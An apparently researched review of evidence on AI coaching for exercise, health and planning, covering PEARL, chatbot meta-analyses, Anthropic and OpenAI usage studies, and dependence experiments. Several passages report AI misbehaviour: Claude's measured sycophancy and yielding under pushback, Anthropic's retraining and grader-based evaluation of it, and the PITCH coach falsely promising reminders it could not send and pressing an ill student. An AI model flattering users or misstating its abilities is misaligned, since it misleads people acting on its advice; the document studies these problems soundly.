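Sweetch's notifications use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, gets a score called a reward for each one, and gradually favours the actions that score well. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google built with the same method to encourage walking and tested in a trial of Fitbit users.

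Each night at midnight, the system gathers data about every user, including their age, answers to a survey about obstacles to exercise, usual step count, trend over the past seven days and the messages they recently received.

The system then estimates the reward for each of 12 possible actions. Each action combines one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, with a delivery time of 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. In 70 or 80 per cent of cases, the system takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks one of the 12 at random, which tests rarely used themes in case they work well. Either way, it then picks a random message on the chosen theme.

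The reward depends on how much the user walks in the 24 hours after the message, compared with similar days before the study:

reward = (steps after the message − usual steps) / usual steps

Suppose a user normally takes 5,000 steps on a weekday but takes 5,500 after a morning message about planning. The reward is (5,500 − 5,000) / 5,000 = 0.10. The system combines this result with other users' results to update its estimates, so the next message depends partly on what seemed to work for similar people.

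A single result is weak evidence that a message worked, since the user might have walked more because of good weather or a missed bus. The system relies on thousands of results to average out such chance effects. During the trial, it came to favour messages about people's ability to exercise and messages sent in the afternoon rather than the morning.

The 24-hour reward can give a high score to a message that gets someone to walk today but makes them mute the app next week. It also doesn't measure automaticity, so the system can't distinguish a walk that helps to form a habit from one that depends on the phone.

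The system also had to send every user one message a day, so it could not learn that some people walk more when they don't get a message. Other designs let the algorithm send no message. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention* describes one such trial, DIAMANTE, which lasted 24 weeks and was for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression.

### What the adaptive reminders added

PEARL randomly assigned 13,463 American adults to four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages. The others received daily messages that the software chose at random, from their answers to the survey about obstacles, or by reinforcement learning. The table shows how many more steps a day people gained in one group than in another, relative to the month before the study:

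| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive messages against no messages | +296 | +210 |
| Adaptive messages against random messages | +218 | +147 |
| Adaptive messages against survey-based messages | +238 | +135 |
| Random messages against no messages | +78 | +63 |
| Survey-based messages against no messages | +58 | +75 |

In the first month, the adaptive messages did significantly better than all three alternatives. By the second month, they did significantly better only than no messages. None of the four comparisons the researchers had chosen as their main test was significant, and the second-month comparison with no messages was not among them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the effects may not last long.

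Even if the benefit is real, it is small, since 210 extra steps take about two minutes to walk. Relative to how much step counts vary between people, the effect size is about 0.10, well below the 0.59 that Harkin and colleagues found for monitoring physical activity. But everyone in PEARL already wore a Fitbit, so the trial measured what messages add to monitoring. Messages cost almost nothing to send, so even a small average benefit could be worthwhile for a company with millions of users.

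The survey-based messages did no better than random ones, which is a disappointing result for coaching tailored to a single survey of a person's obstacles. Some messages were based on wrong assumptions, such as that the user had pavements or stairs nearby. A chatbot could ask about such details, but PEARL's messages came from a fixed collection.

The main analysis included only 7,711 people, or 57 per cent of those randomised. Some of the others turned out to walk too much to be eligible, and some wore their trackers too little. The proportion was similar in all four groups (55 to 59 per cent), so uneven losses probably don't explain the result. But the analysis leaves out people who stopped wearing the tracker, and they may also have stopped walking.

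People who received no messages also became more active. They averaged 6,050 steps in the first month, compared with about 5,600 for the whole sample beforehand. This rise was larger than the benefit of the adaptive messages, so a simple before-and-after comparison can be very misleading. Spring weather may have contributed to the rise, and people who join a study after an unusually inactive month often return to normal without help.

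*NudgeRank* (2024), an even larger study, found a similar benefit. Its system sent daily personalised messages to 84,764 randomly selected users of a health app for 12 weeks, and they took 6.2 per cent more steps than users who received no messages. People who opened at least three messages averaged 4,445 steps a day, compared with 2,491 for those who opened none, but this may be because active people are more interested in messages about exercise.

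### Chatbots for smoking, diet and sleep

Meta-analyses of chatbots tend to show larger effects than these big trials of reminders. *Digital Educational Strategies to Implement Evidence-Based Care for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis of 19 trials with 3,567 participants. Effect sizes ranged from 0.28 to 0.59 for exercise, fruit and vegetable intake, and sleep. Daily walking rose by 735 steps, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots can help to boost physical activity, diet and sleep quality*. Conversation may work better than one-way messages, but publication bias may also have inflated the averages.

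Later estimates are lower, though they cover different people and programmes. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of chatbots for adolescents and young adults, found an effect of 0.11 on health behaviour in six trials. *Effects of Stand-Alone Digital Lifestyle Interventions on Weight-Related Outcomes in Adults*, by Lee and Park, pooled 19 trials of programmes without individual human support, including apps, websites and text messages. The effect on weight and related measures was 0.26, and it was largest in trials that compared the programme with a waiting list. Lee and Park expect the effect in a new trial to fall between −0.16 and 0.68, so a particular app might have no effect.

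They translate the average into an extra weight loss of 2.6 to 6.6 kilograms, which seems high. Multiplying 0.26 by a spread in body weight of 10 to 25 kilograms gives roughly those figures. If some of the effect sizes came from changes in weight, which vary much less from person to person than weight itself, the true loss would be smaller.

Some of the strongest evidence is on quitting smoking. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a Spanish trial that recruited 513 smokers at 34 primary care centres and gave 242 of them a chatbot and 271 usual care. After six months, more people in the chatbot group had stopped smoking, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction*. The researchers confirmed this with biochemical tests rather than relying on smokers' own reports. Because the comparison was with usual care rather than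 equally frequent contact with a person, the trial doesn't show that the conversation itself was responsible.

The evidence on diet is more mixed. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a 12-week study of Paola, a virtual coach for exercise and the Mediterranean diet. The 81 participants exercised for an extra 110 minutes a week and lost 1.3 kilograms on average, and 90 per cent stayed until the end. But the study had no comparison group, and according to the review, larger controlled studies have been less encouraging. Fu, Burns and colleagues (2026) found too little research on sleep to draw firm conclusions (*The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*).

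### Newer coaches that use wearable data

Most of this evidence concerns systems older than the language models of 2026. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review from July 2026, found 13 studies with a median of 66 participants. Only three studies measured activity objectively.

The newest wearable coaches have been tested even less for their effect on people's habits. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026) describes a wearable device for low- and middle-income countries that lets people ask a language model about their data through WhatsApp. Twenty people tried it for four days. Their average rating of how accessible their health data were rose from 2.15 to 4.00, while their average rating of their own activity rose only from 2.85 to 3.05. The trial had no comparison group, so even the larger change may partly reflect enthusiasm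 for a new device.

*Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), from November, presents a more ambitious system that uses wearable data to project how a person's health might change if they slept or exercised differently, then bases a coaching plan on the result. Clinicians and lifestyle coaches rated the plans without knowing where they came from. The system learned from observational data rather than experiments, so if people who walk more also eat better, it may attribute some of the benefit of their diet to walking. The researchers have yet to test whether anyone follows the plans or becomes healthier.

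### Whether the gains last

Few studies have followed participants after the support ends. Only five of the 33 chatbot studies whose outcomes Fu and colleagues compared did so. Improvements in smoking lasted, but improvements in stress and symptoms of disordered eating did not consistently last. Smoking may differ because someone who has quit only has to avoid starting again, whereas exercise takes new effort every week.

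The year-long diabetes trial doesn't answer the question either, because both programmes ran until the final measurements. Use of Sweetch fell gradually over the year. Half the people in Lalani and colleagues' analysis opened it on at most 98 of about 330 days. The most frequent users were more likely to meet the benchmark than the least frequent, but, as with Vici, this doesn't show that heavier use helped them meet it. People who stopped opening the app may have given up or learned what they needed.

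PEARL lasted 60 days, close to the median time that Lally and colleagues found for a habit to form. That would have been a good time to stop the messages and keep counting steps, but Lee and colleagues report no such follow-up. Their data show only that the benefit was already shrinking while the messages continued.

Human contact might help people stick with a programme. *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction* describes a three-month study of people trying to reduce their body fat. Participants found it hard to maintain healthy behaviour with AI messages alone, and fewer dropped out when they also received video messages from a person. This result doesn't show whether people keep up the behaviour after the programme ends.

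### Goals that no sensor can record

Adaptive reminders are the hardest of these methods to use for other goals. PEARL's system needed a score within a day, and no device can measure a day's progress towards choosing a career or repairing a friendship. Developers could have people rate their own progress each day and use those ratings as the reward, but the system might then learn to send messages that make people feel successful whether or not they are making progress. People's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of PEARL's messages were not among the most important factors the system used to predict how much they would walk.

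The evidence on conversation applies more widely. Adding Beebo to an app that already had plans and tracking did not detectably increase activity, and Leon produced little detectable progress beyond that from a written questionnaire. The trials had similar results with different goals and measures, though neither was precise enough to rule out a modest benefit. The quick start with Sweetch should also carry over to other goals, since people can open an app without waiting for an appointment.

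Bloom's trial also suggests that, for goals that leave no digital record, asking people what they did recently is a better measure than asking how satisfied they are. Satisfaction with their own activity rose more among people with the chatbot (1.4 points) than among those without it (1.0), although their watches showed no greater increase in activity. The amount of exercise people reported doing in the past seven days rose almost equally in the two groups, in line with the watch data.

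Researchers studying other goals should therefore ask about specific recent actions as well as general progress. Job seekers, for example, could report how many applications they sent last week. This only partly solves the problem, because sending more applications is not always the best way to find a suitable job, and some goals, such as becoming a more patient parent, have no obvious action to count.

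## How people use AI for guidance and planning

Usage records show what people ask AI for on their own, whereas in trials researchers decide what participants will discuss with an AI coach. AI companies hold most of these records and publish summaries of them. Researchers have also collected smaller sets by giving students coaching software and saving the conversations.

### How common guidance is

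Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the most direct count. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, randomly sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, or about 6 per cent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. That would include "Should I take this job?" but not a general question about the job market.

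Health and wellness made up 27 per cent of the guidance conversations, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and personal finance 11 per cent. Personal development, the category closest to coaching, had a smaller share than any of these. But someone who wants advice on exercising more might count under health, and someone who asks for a revision timetable might not count at all, because that is a task, not guidance. The 6 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much people use Claude as a coach.

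Nor does it show how many people seek guidance. If a small group asked for it all the time and nobody else ever did, the share of people could be as low as 6 per cent. If everyone had 20 conversations and each had a 6 per cent chance of being about guidance, the share who asked at least once would be:

1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.71

Researchers would have to survey users, or follow the same accounts over time, to find out where between these extremes the truth lies.

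OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* sorts messages into broader categories. It summarises a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, in which 49 per cent of messages were "asking", 40 per cent "doing" and 11 per cent "expressing". About 70 per cent of use was unrelated to work. OpenAI (2026) defines "asking" as any request for information or advice, which includes questions about the boiling point of water as well as about ending a marriage. The share of messages seeking personal guidance could therefore be much smaller than 49 per cent.

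OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) still lists practical guidance among the leading uses, along with writing and seeking information, and reports that asking remains the largest category outside work. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady fall in work-related messages on consumer accounts between July 2024 and December 2025. People may have been using ChatGPT more in their private lives, but some may have moved their work to company accounts, which the data exclude.

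Differences in definition also make companies' figures hard to compare. According to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026), OpenAI estimates that more than 5 per cent of ChatGPT messages concern health care. Personal guidance on health made up about 1.6 per cent of the Claude sample (27 per cent of 6 per cent). But OpenAI's figure includes questions about bills and insurance, and counts messages rather than conversations, so people who write many messages count for more.

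### How software sorts conversations that nobody reads

Both companies use software to classify conversations so that staff don't have to read them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes its tool, Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the person wants, and Claude answers that question for each conversation. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open questions, it groups similar answers and Claude describes each group. The researcher sees only the counts and descriptions, and the tool drops any group too small to protect people's privacy.

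The method can go wrong in several ways. If a question has no "not applicable" option, Claude will answer it even when the conversation contains no evidence. In Anthropic's example, the question is about people's attitudes to running, and Claude might answer that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running because reading is sedentary. Claude also tends to describe minor problems in strong terms, so ordinary agreement with a user can end up in a group labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Finally, each conversation goes into only one group, so a chat about bad sleep, a bad boss and a failing marriage would count only once. About 10 per cent of conversations cover several topics.

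When Anthropic checked the tool by hand, about 3 per cent of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description. The check covered only topics and did not test how well Claude judges a chatbot's behaviour or a user's feelings, so the shares for health and careers deserve more trust than any figure for sycophancy.

### Sycophancy in guidance conversations

In the guidance study, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The study found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of guidance conversations, rising to 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into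 ordinary friendliness.

Conversations about relationships made up about a third of all sycophantic conversations. In the other domains combined, the rate of sycophancy works out at about 7 per cent. At that rate, someone who asked for advice every week for six months would have about two sycophantic conversations.

Errors by the classifier could change these rates considerably. Suppose it caught 90 per cent of sycophantic conversations but also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the measured rate would be:

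0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% ≈ 9%

About half of the flagged conversations would then be false alarms. The same errors would matter less where sycophancy is common, since a measured rate of 25 per cent would mean a true rate of about 24 per cent. The high rate for relationships is therefore more reliable than the overall rate of 9 per cent. Anthropic's main report does not include the classifier's error rates, though its staff checked a small number of its classifications on conversations that users had agreed to share.

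Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against what Claude had told them (18 per cent, compared with 9 per cent when they didn't). Users pushed back in 21 per cent of relationship conversations and in an average of 15 per cent elsewhere, and Anthropic offers this as one reason for the high rate in relationships. But the extra pushback can explain very little of it. If pushback had the same effect in every domain, the expected rates would be:

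Relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 10.9%

Other domains: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% ≈ 10.4%

That difference is only half a percentage point, and the measured rate for relationships was 25 per cent. Probably either the one-sided stories people tell about their relationships matter more, or Claude gives way more easily when the argument is about a partner. A user who pushes back may also be right, and a classifier may struggle to tell when Claude is giving in and when it is rightly changing its answer because it learned something new.

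### How Anthropic tested a retrained model

Anthropic used these results to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and created fictional relationship problems that included them. For each problem, the model in training wrote two replies, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave.

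The researchers tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, and graded what it wrote next. This is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. In one case, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

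Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other topics. The new training may not account for all of the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models and Anthropic did not test a version without that training. Claude also graded the replies in both training and testing, so Opus 4.7 may partly have learned to write replies that Claude rates well. The result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how common sycophancy is in everyday use, because all the test conversations had already gone wrong.

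### Handing over consequential tasks

Anthropic chose the questions in its own study, but in August 2026 it described a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but had no other control over the findings. The researchers never saw the conversations. The METR study concerns programming. Early results from Oxford show that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where it refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth may improve people's mood, or cheerful people may get warmer replies.

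The Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is the most relevant to guidance. It used Claude to rate the stakes of 249,834 conversations from late April and early May 2026, based on how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. About 34 per cent of the conversations contained no task to rate.

| Stakes | Example given to the classifier | Share of rated conversations | Share of all conversations |
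|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | Draft of a team presentation | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | E-mail to a client that needs careful wording | 44% | 29% |
| High stakes | Contract with legal liability | 12% | 8% |

56 per cent of the rated conversations, or about 37 per cent of all conversations, involved a task that was at least consequential. Anthropic's summary gives the figure as over half of Claude conversations, which is true only if it excludes conversations without a task.

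The scale works better for office tasks than for personal matters. Its instructions exclude open-ended exploration and questions that don't lead to a document or other product, so a long conversation about whether to have children might get no rating. They also give more weight to tasks that other people will see. On a scale from 0 to 3, guidance on personal health and lifestyle averaged 1.19, software development 1.37, career support 1.70, and legal and financial guidance 2.14.

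In 72 per cent of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. Claude did most or all of the work in 18 per cent of all conversations, but in only 5 per cent of those about personal medical guidance. These figures measure who steered the conversation, so a person who asks all the questions about a diet and then follows every answer would still count as leading. The 72 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how much users depend on Claude.

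People seemed to take more care when more was at stake. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones, and users were less likely to use Claude's output unchanged (13 per cent against 21 per cent). But they reworked it less often in high-stakes conversations than in consequential ones, and more often just asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that this weakens human oversight where it matters most. That may be true of a contract, but it is sensible to ask for an explanation before making a medical decision.

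The researchers did little to test Claude's ratings. For each question, they compared Claude's answers with their own on 10 public conversations. The answers matched 56 per cent of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until the answers matched on all 10. Because they checked the instructions on the same conversations they had used to improve them, the final score shows little about accuracy on new conversations. Even a perfect score on 10 new ones would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 70 per cent.

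Comparing the two studies also shows that transcripts can be hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues found that when users responded to a problem by challenging Claude's reasoning, the outcome was productive (clarification, refinement or learning) 81.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic found twice as much sycophancy when users pushed back. Users who challenge Claude may often be correcting a real mistake, but the disagreement also ends if Claude simply gives in, and a classifier might count that as productive.

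### After the conversation

Usage records stop when the user closes the chat. If someone asks whether to leave their job and resigns a week later, the record doesn't include the resignation or its results. A user who never returns may have solved the problem, ignored the advice or asked a different chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute had to contact its trial participants again to find out whether they had followed GPT-4o's advice, and most said they had.

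Records also can't show what people would have done without AI. In the guidance study, 22 per cent of users mentioned seeking support elsewhere, such as from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. Many of the others may have done so too but had no reason to mention it. Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. Without it, they might have had no advice at all, while other users might have talked to a friend.

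Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance. Interviews could show who acted on it and how things turned out, but people can only guess what they would have done without it.

### Daily planning with PITCH

Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026), in *Having Lunch Now*, studied PITCH, a GPT-4 planning coach in the workplace chat program Slack. In October 2024, 12 graduate students used it for 14 days. PITCH messaged them every morning to ask about their plans and every evening to ask how the day had gone, which produced 336 conversations. For one week it kept to general planning and reflection, and for the other it picked a specific goal for each conversation, such as mindfulness or a period of undisturbed work.

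On average, students set out plans in 40 per cent of their morning turns. In the evening, they reported progress in 30 per cent and reflected on the day in 22 per cent. These figures mostly show that students answered the questions PITCH asked. The updates that five of the 12 students sent between check-ins are more telling. One student listed the tasks they had finished and added "having lunch now". Abbas and colleagues interpret these updates as a sign that students felt accountable. The students also knew that researchers were collecting their messages, so some may have felt accountable to the researchers.

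Students often treated PITCH's suggestions as a starting point. One explained that two meetings in a row left no time for a five-minute mindfulness break. PITCH suggested a few deep breaths between the meetings instead, and the student agreed and reported that evening that it had helped. Ten students accepted at least one suggestion and 11 refused at least one. Students gave a reason or some background in 39 per cent of refusals.

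PITCH did not always use the explanation. When one student wrote that breaks interrupted their flow and asked it not to "generalize productivity for me", PITCH proposed scheduling a break. When another had a migraine, PITCH expressed sympathy, then asked three more times for a commitment to a session of focused work, until the student refused. Specific goals seemed to make this worse. In the week with specific goals, students accepted suggestions more often (10.5 per cent of turns, compared with 6.6), but their refusals tripled from 1.2 to 3.7 per cent.

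PITCH was also bad at taking turns. It often asked two questions at once and replied to the first part of an answer before the student had typed the rest. It answered each goodbye with another goodbye. Students didn't answer its last message in 109 of the 336 conversations, but some may have stopped replying because they found no other way to end the chat.

PITCH's most serious failure was promising to do things it could not do. One student asked for a reminder about a database course. PITCH agreed, although it couldn't send one, and when the student asked about the task the next day, it replied that they hadn't mentioned any tasks. It would have been better to say that it couldn't send reminders, since a person who expects one may not write the task down. Reminders are now easy to add, but any coach that misstates its abilities can cause the same problem.

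Abbas and colleagues did not test whether the students got more done. All but one studied computer science, and they had volunteered to try an AI productivity coach, so other people might be less patient with it.

### GROW after use became optional

Shah and colleagues recruited 35 undergraduates for a trial of GROW, the goal-setting coach for students, and 30 completed the study. Participants had to use GROW for four days and could then choose whether to continue for another three.

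At the end, 87 per cent rated the chatbot somewhat or very helpful for their goals, and 80 per cent for their well-being. Some students liked that GROW remembered details, such as a student's midterm exams, and asked about them later, but others found the chatbot repetitive. One complained that "it always agrees with me" and wanted more questions, so at least some users notice and dislike sycophancy.

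Well-being scores fell slightly, by about 0.15 points, during the compulsory days and rose by about 0.45 points afterwards. The study had no control group, and the rise came when many students were using GROW less, so the rise is weak evidence that the coach helped. Exams may also have affected the scores.

Once use became optional, 11 students kept using GROW every day, five used it intermittently, six returned once or twice and eight stopped. Some of those who stopped had reached their goals, but students who cut back more often blamed their workload. This suggests that people may stop using a planning tool when they have the most to plan.

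Some users also wanted stronger reminders, since they had to start each conversation with GROW themselves. PITCH messaged users first, which sometimes bothered those who were ill or overworked. A coach could avoid both problems by messaging first and accepting "not today" as an answer.

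## Evidence on dependence and on handing over reflection

Eleven of the students in the GROW trial kept using the tool every day once they were free to stop, but that doesn't show whether they could have planned without it. Someone who uses a tool daily may manage well when it breaks, while someone else may open it only once a month because they no longer trust themselves with a big decision.

### Use, reliance, offloading and dependence

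Suppose someone plans the coming week with an AI coach every Sunday evening. That could involve any of these patterns, and each needs different evidence:

| Pattern | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | The person opens the coach often | Usage records |
| Useful reliance | The person manages better with the coach, and no worse without it than if they had never used it | Better results with the coach, and ordinary results after it has gone |
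| Cognitive offloading | The coach does mental work the person would otherwise do, such as remembering tasks or working out why last week went badly | A record of who produced the plan or the explanation |
| Dependence | Without the coach, the person manages worse than if they had never used it, or doesn't try | Worse planning, or more giving up, than among similar people who never had a coach |

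People lose little by letting a coach keep track of their dentist appointments. Letting it decide what matters most this week is riskier, because people may find out what they want partly by working on that question themselves.

Some people who depend on an AI coach might still be able to plan well on their own but feel too anxious to try. A test of planning skill would miss this unless researchers also let participants choose whether to plan.

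### The withdrawal test

Researchers could test for dependence directly by taking the coach away from a randomly chosen group after several months, then measuring how well people plan, follow through and reflect. For planning, they could give people a list of commitments and ask for a workable plan for the week, which judges would score without knowing who had used a coach. For follow-through, they could check how much of the work people completed. For reflection, they could ask for a written account of a recent setback and score whether it identifies causes the person could change.

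A test of dependence, like a trial of habits, needs to compare people who lose their coach with people who never had one. Only a lasting fall below the level of those who never had a coach would be evidence of dependence. A bad first week proves little, because people need time to adjust after losing any familiar tool.

No published trial appears to have tested whether people can plan or reflect alone after support from an AI coach ends. Only a few health chatbot trials followed people after support ended, and they measured outcomes such as smoking and stress instead. *WSCoach* (2025) provides a small piece of evidence. It describes a wearable device that makes a sound when the wearer says a word they want to avoid. After training ended, its users did better than users of an app that gave feedback only after each conversation. The benefits of practice with a coaching tool can therefore last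 after people stop using it, at least for a narrow speech habit.

### Two weeks without AI

The closest experiment involved general AI assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

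The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and interacted with more people in person (by 0.18). Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Time spent working did not differ reliably between the groups.

At the end of the two weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in how competent or autonomous they felt. If participants had depended on ChatGPT to manage their lives, they should have felt less competent without it. Two weeks later, when everyone could use AI again, the people who had gone without it for longer felt more competent and more autonomous (0.18 for each). The $80 bonus they had just earned for two weeks of self-restraint may have made them feel more capable, regardless of how AI had affected them.

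This is some evidence against widespread severe dependence among ordinary users. But Zhao and colleagues excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week. About 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the end of the main study, which makes the groups less comparable. The researchers measured hours of work rather than what people got done, and they did not test planning or reflection. Someone whose AI coach has planned every week for a year might find two weeks without it harder than these participants did.

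Using a chatbot daily doesn't always make people want to continue. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games as a daily task. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had continued at all, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group.

### Emotional dependence on ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked. One personal prompt asked ChatGPT to help the user reflect on what they were most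 grateful for, as an AI journaling app might.

In this study, emotional dependence meant feeling distressed when apart from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use that harmed the rest of a person's life. People who spent more time using ChatGPT had more of both at the end of the month, and were also lonelier and socialised less.

Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Loneliness may have led people to talk for longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and dependent people were near the start, but this adjustment can't account for events during the month, such as the end of a relationship.

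The comparisons between assigned topics and formats are more informative. For the same amount of use, people given personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own, but slightly lonelier. Voice users were slightly less dependent than text users. These differences are less certain than they look, because the assigned format changed how long people talked, so adjusting for time undoes some of the randomisation. The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall, because every group used a chatbot.

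The trial is weak evidence about dependence on AI for managing one's life. Five minutes a day is about the length of a coaching check-in, but the questionnaire measured whether people would miss the chatbot, and a person can depend on a planning app without feeling attached to it. The results suggest that reflecting on personal matters is not enough on its own to make people attached. A businesslike coach might not prevent attachment either, since dependence rose more steeply with use among people given impersonal topics than among those who chose their own.

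### Performance after AI help ends

Experiments on problem-solving come closer to the withdrawal test because they take the AI away and measure what people can do. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

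Pupils who had an ordinary version of ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but then scored 17 per cent worse on a test taken without it, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. A third group, whose version gave hints but not answers, solved 127 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI and did about as well as them on the test. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, Knowledge at Wharton reports. If the same is true of planning, asking users whether a coach has made them better at it will not reveal a problem.

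*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in adults after a session of about 15 minutes. In three experiments with 1,222 people, some had an AI assistant for a series of problems and then lost it without warning. Two experiments used fraction problems and the third used reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem, and in the fraction experiments wrong answers had no penalty, so skipping was a sign of giving up.

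In the first experiment, people who had used GPT-5 solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent of people who had worked alone. They skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent. Part of this gap may be an artefact. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. The second experiment fixed this with a pretest that everyone took unaided:

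| Group in the second experiment | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (277 people) | 77% | 7% |
| Access to AI (308 people) | 71% | 10% |
| – mostly asked for answers (189) | 65% | 13% |
| – mostly asked for hints or explanations (82) | 76% | 5% |
| – said they did not use it (37) | 89% | 7% |

The overall gap in solving shrank to a small effect (d = −0.20), and the gap in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The harm seemed to fall on people who asked the AI for answers. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it did better than the group without AI. This suggests that more capable or determined people were less likely to ask for answers. The groups had similar pretest scores, though three easy problems may not have been enough to reveal such differences.

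Lack of practice could explain much of the result, because people without AI worked through 11 more problems before the final ones, while people who copied answers did not. In that case, the people who copied failed to gain a skill. The finding should therefore apply more to a student who has never had to organise their own time and lets a coach do it from the first term than to an adult who has already had 20 years of practice running a household. Planning also differs from fractions because the coach can't know the full answer. The user still has to say what they want, how tired they are and whether the children are ill.

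Giving up may carry over more easily than loss of skill. Someone used to getting a finished plan in seconds might lose patience with writing their own, even if they were able to. But Liu and colleagues tested this only within a single session, and suddenly losing a helpful tool may annoy people for a few minutes without changing how they behave the next week.

The results of both studies favour coaches that ask questions and give hints over coaches that provide a complete plan. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides people to ask an AI for specific help with a problem. People who used it retained more knowledge than people who used a baseline tool (gains of 1.9 and 0.3 points). The two groups did not differ reliably in how well they said they regulated their own learning, so better retention of a subject may not bring better self-management.

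### Flattery and the wish to return

People may also return to an AI coach because it makes them feel good about themselves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the one most like real use, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a critical AI.

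People who talked to the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They were also more inclined to use the AI again for similar questions, rating this 13 per cent higher (roughly 5.3 against 4.7).

Cheng and colleagues describe this as dependence, but they measured participants' intention to return, once, straight after the conversation. That intention predicts more frequent use, but it doesn't show that anyone had become less able to settle a quarrel without AI. Stanford University (2026) quotes Cheng's worry that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. The worry is reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it.

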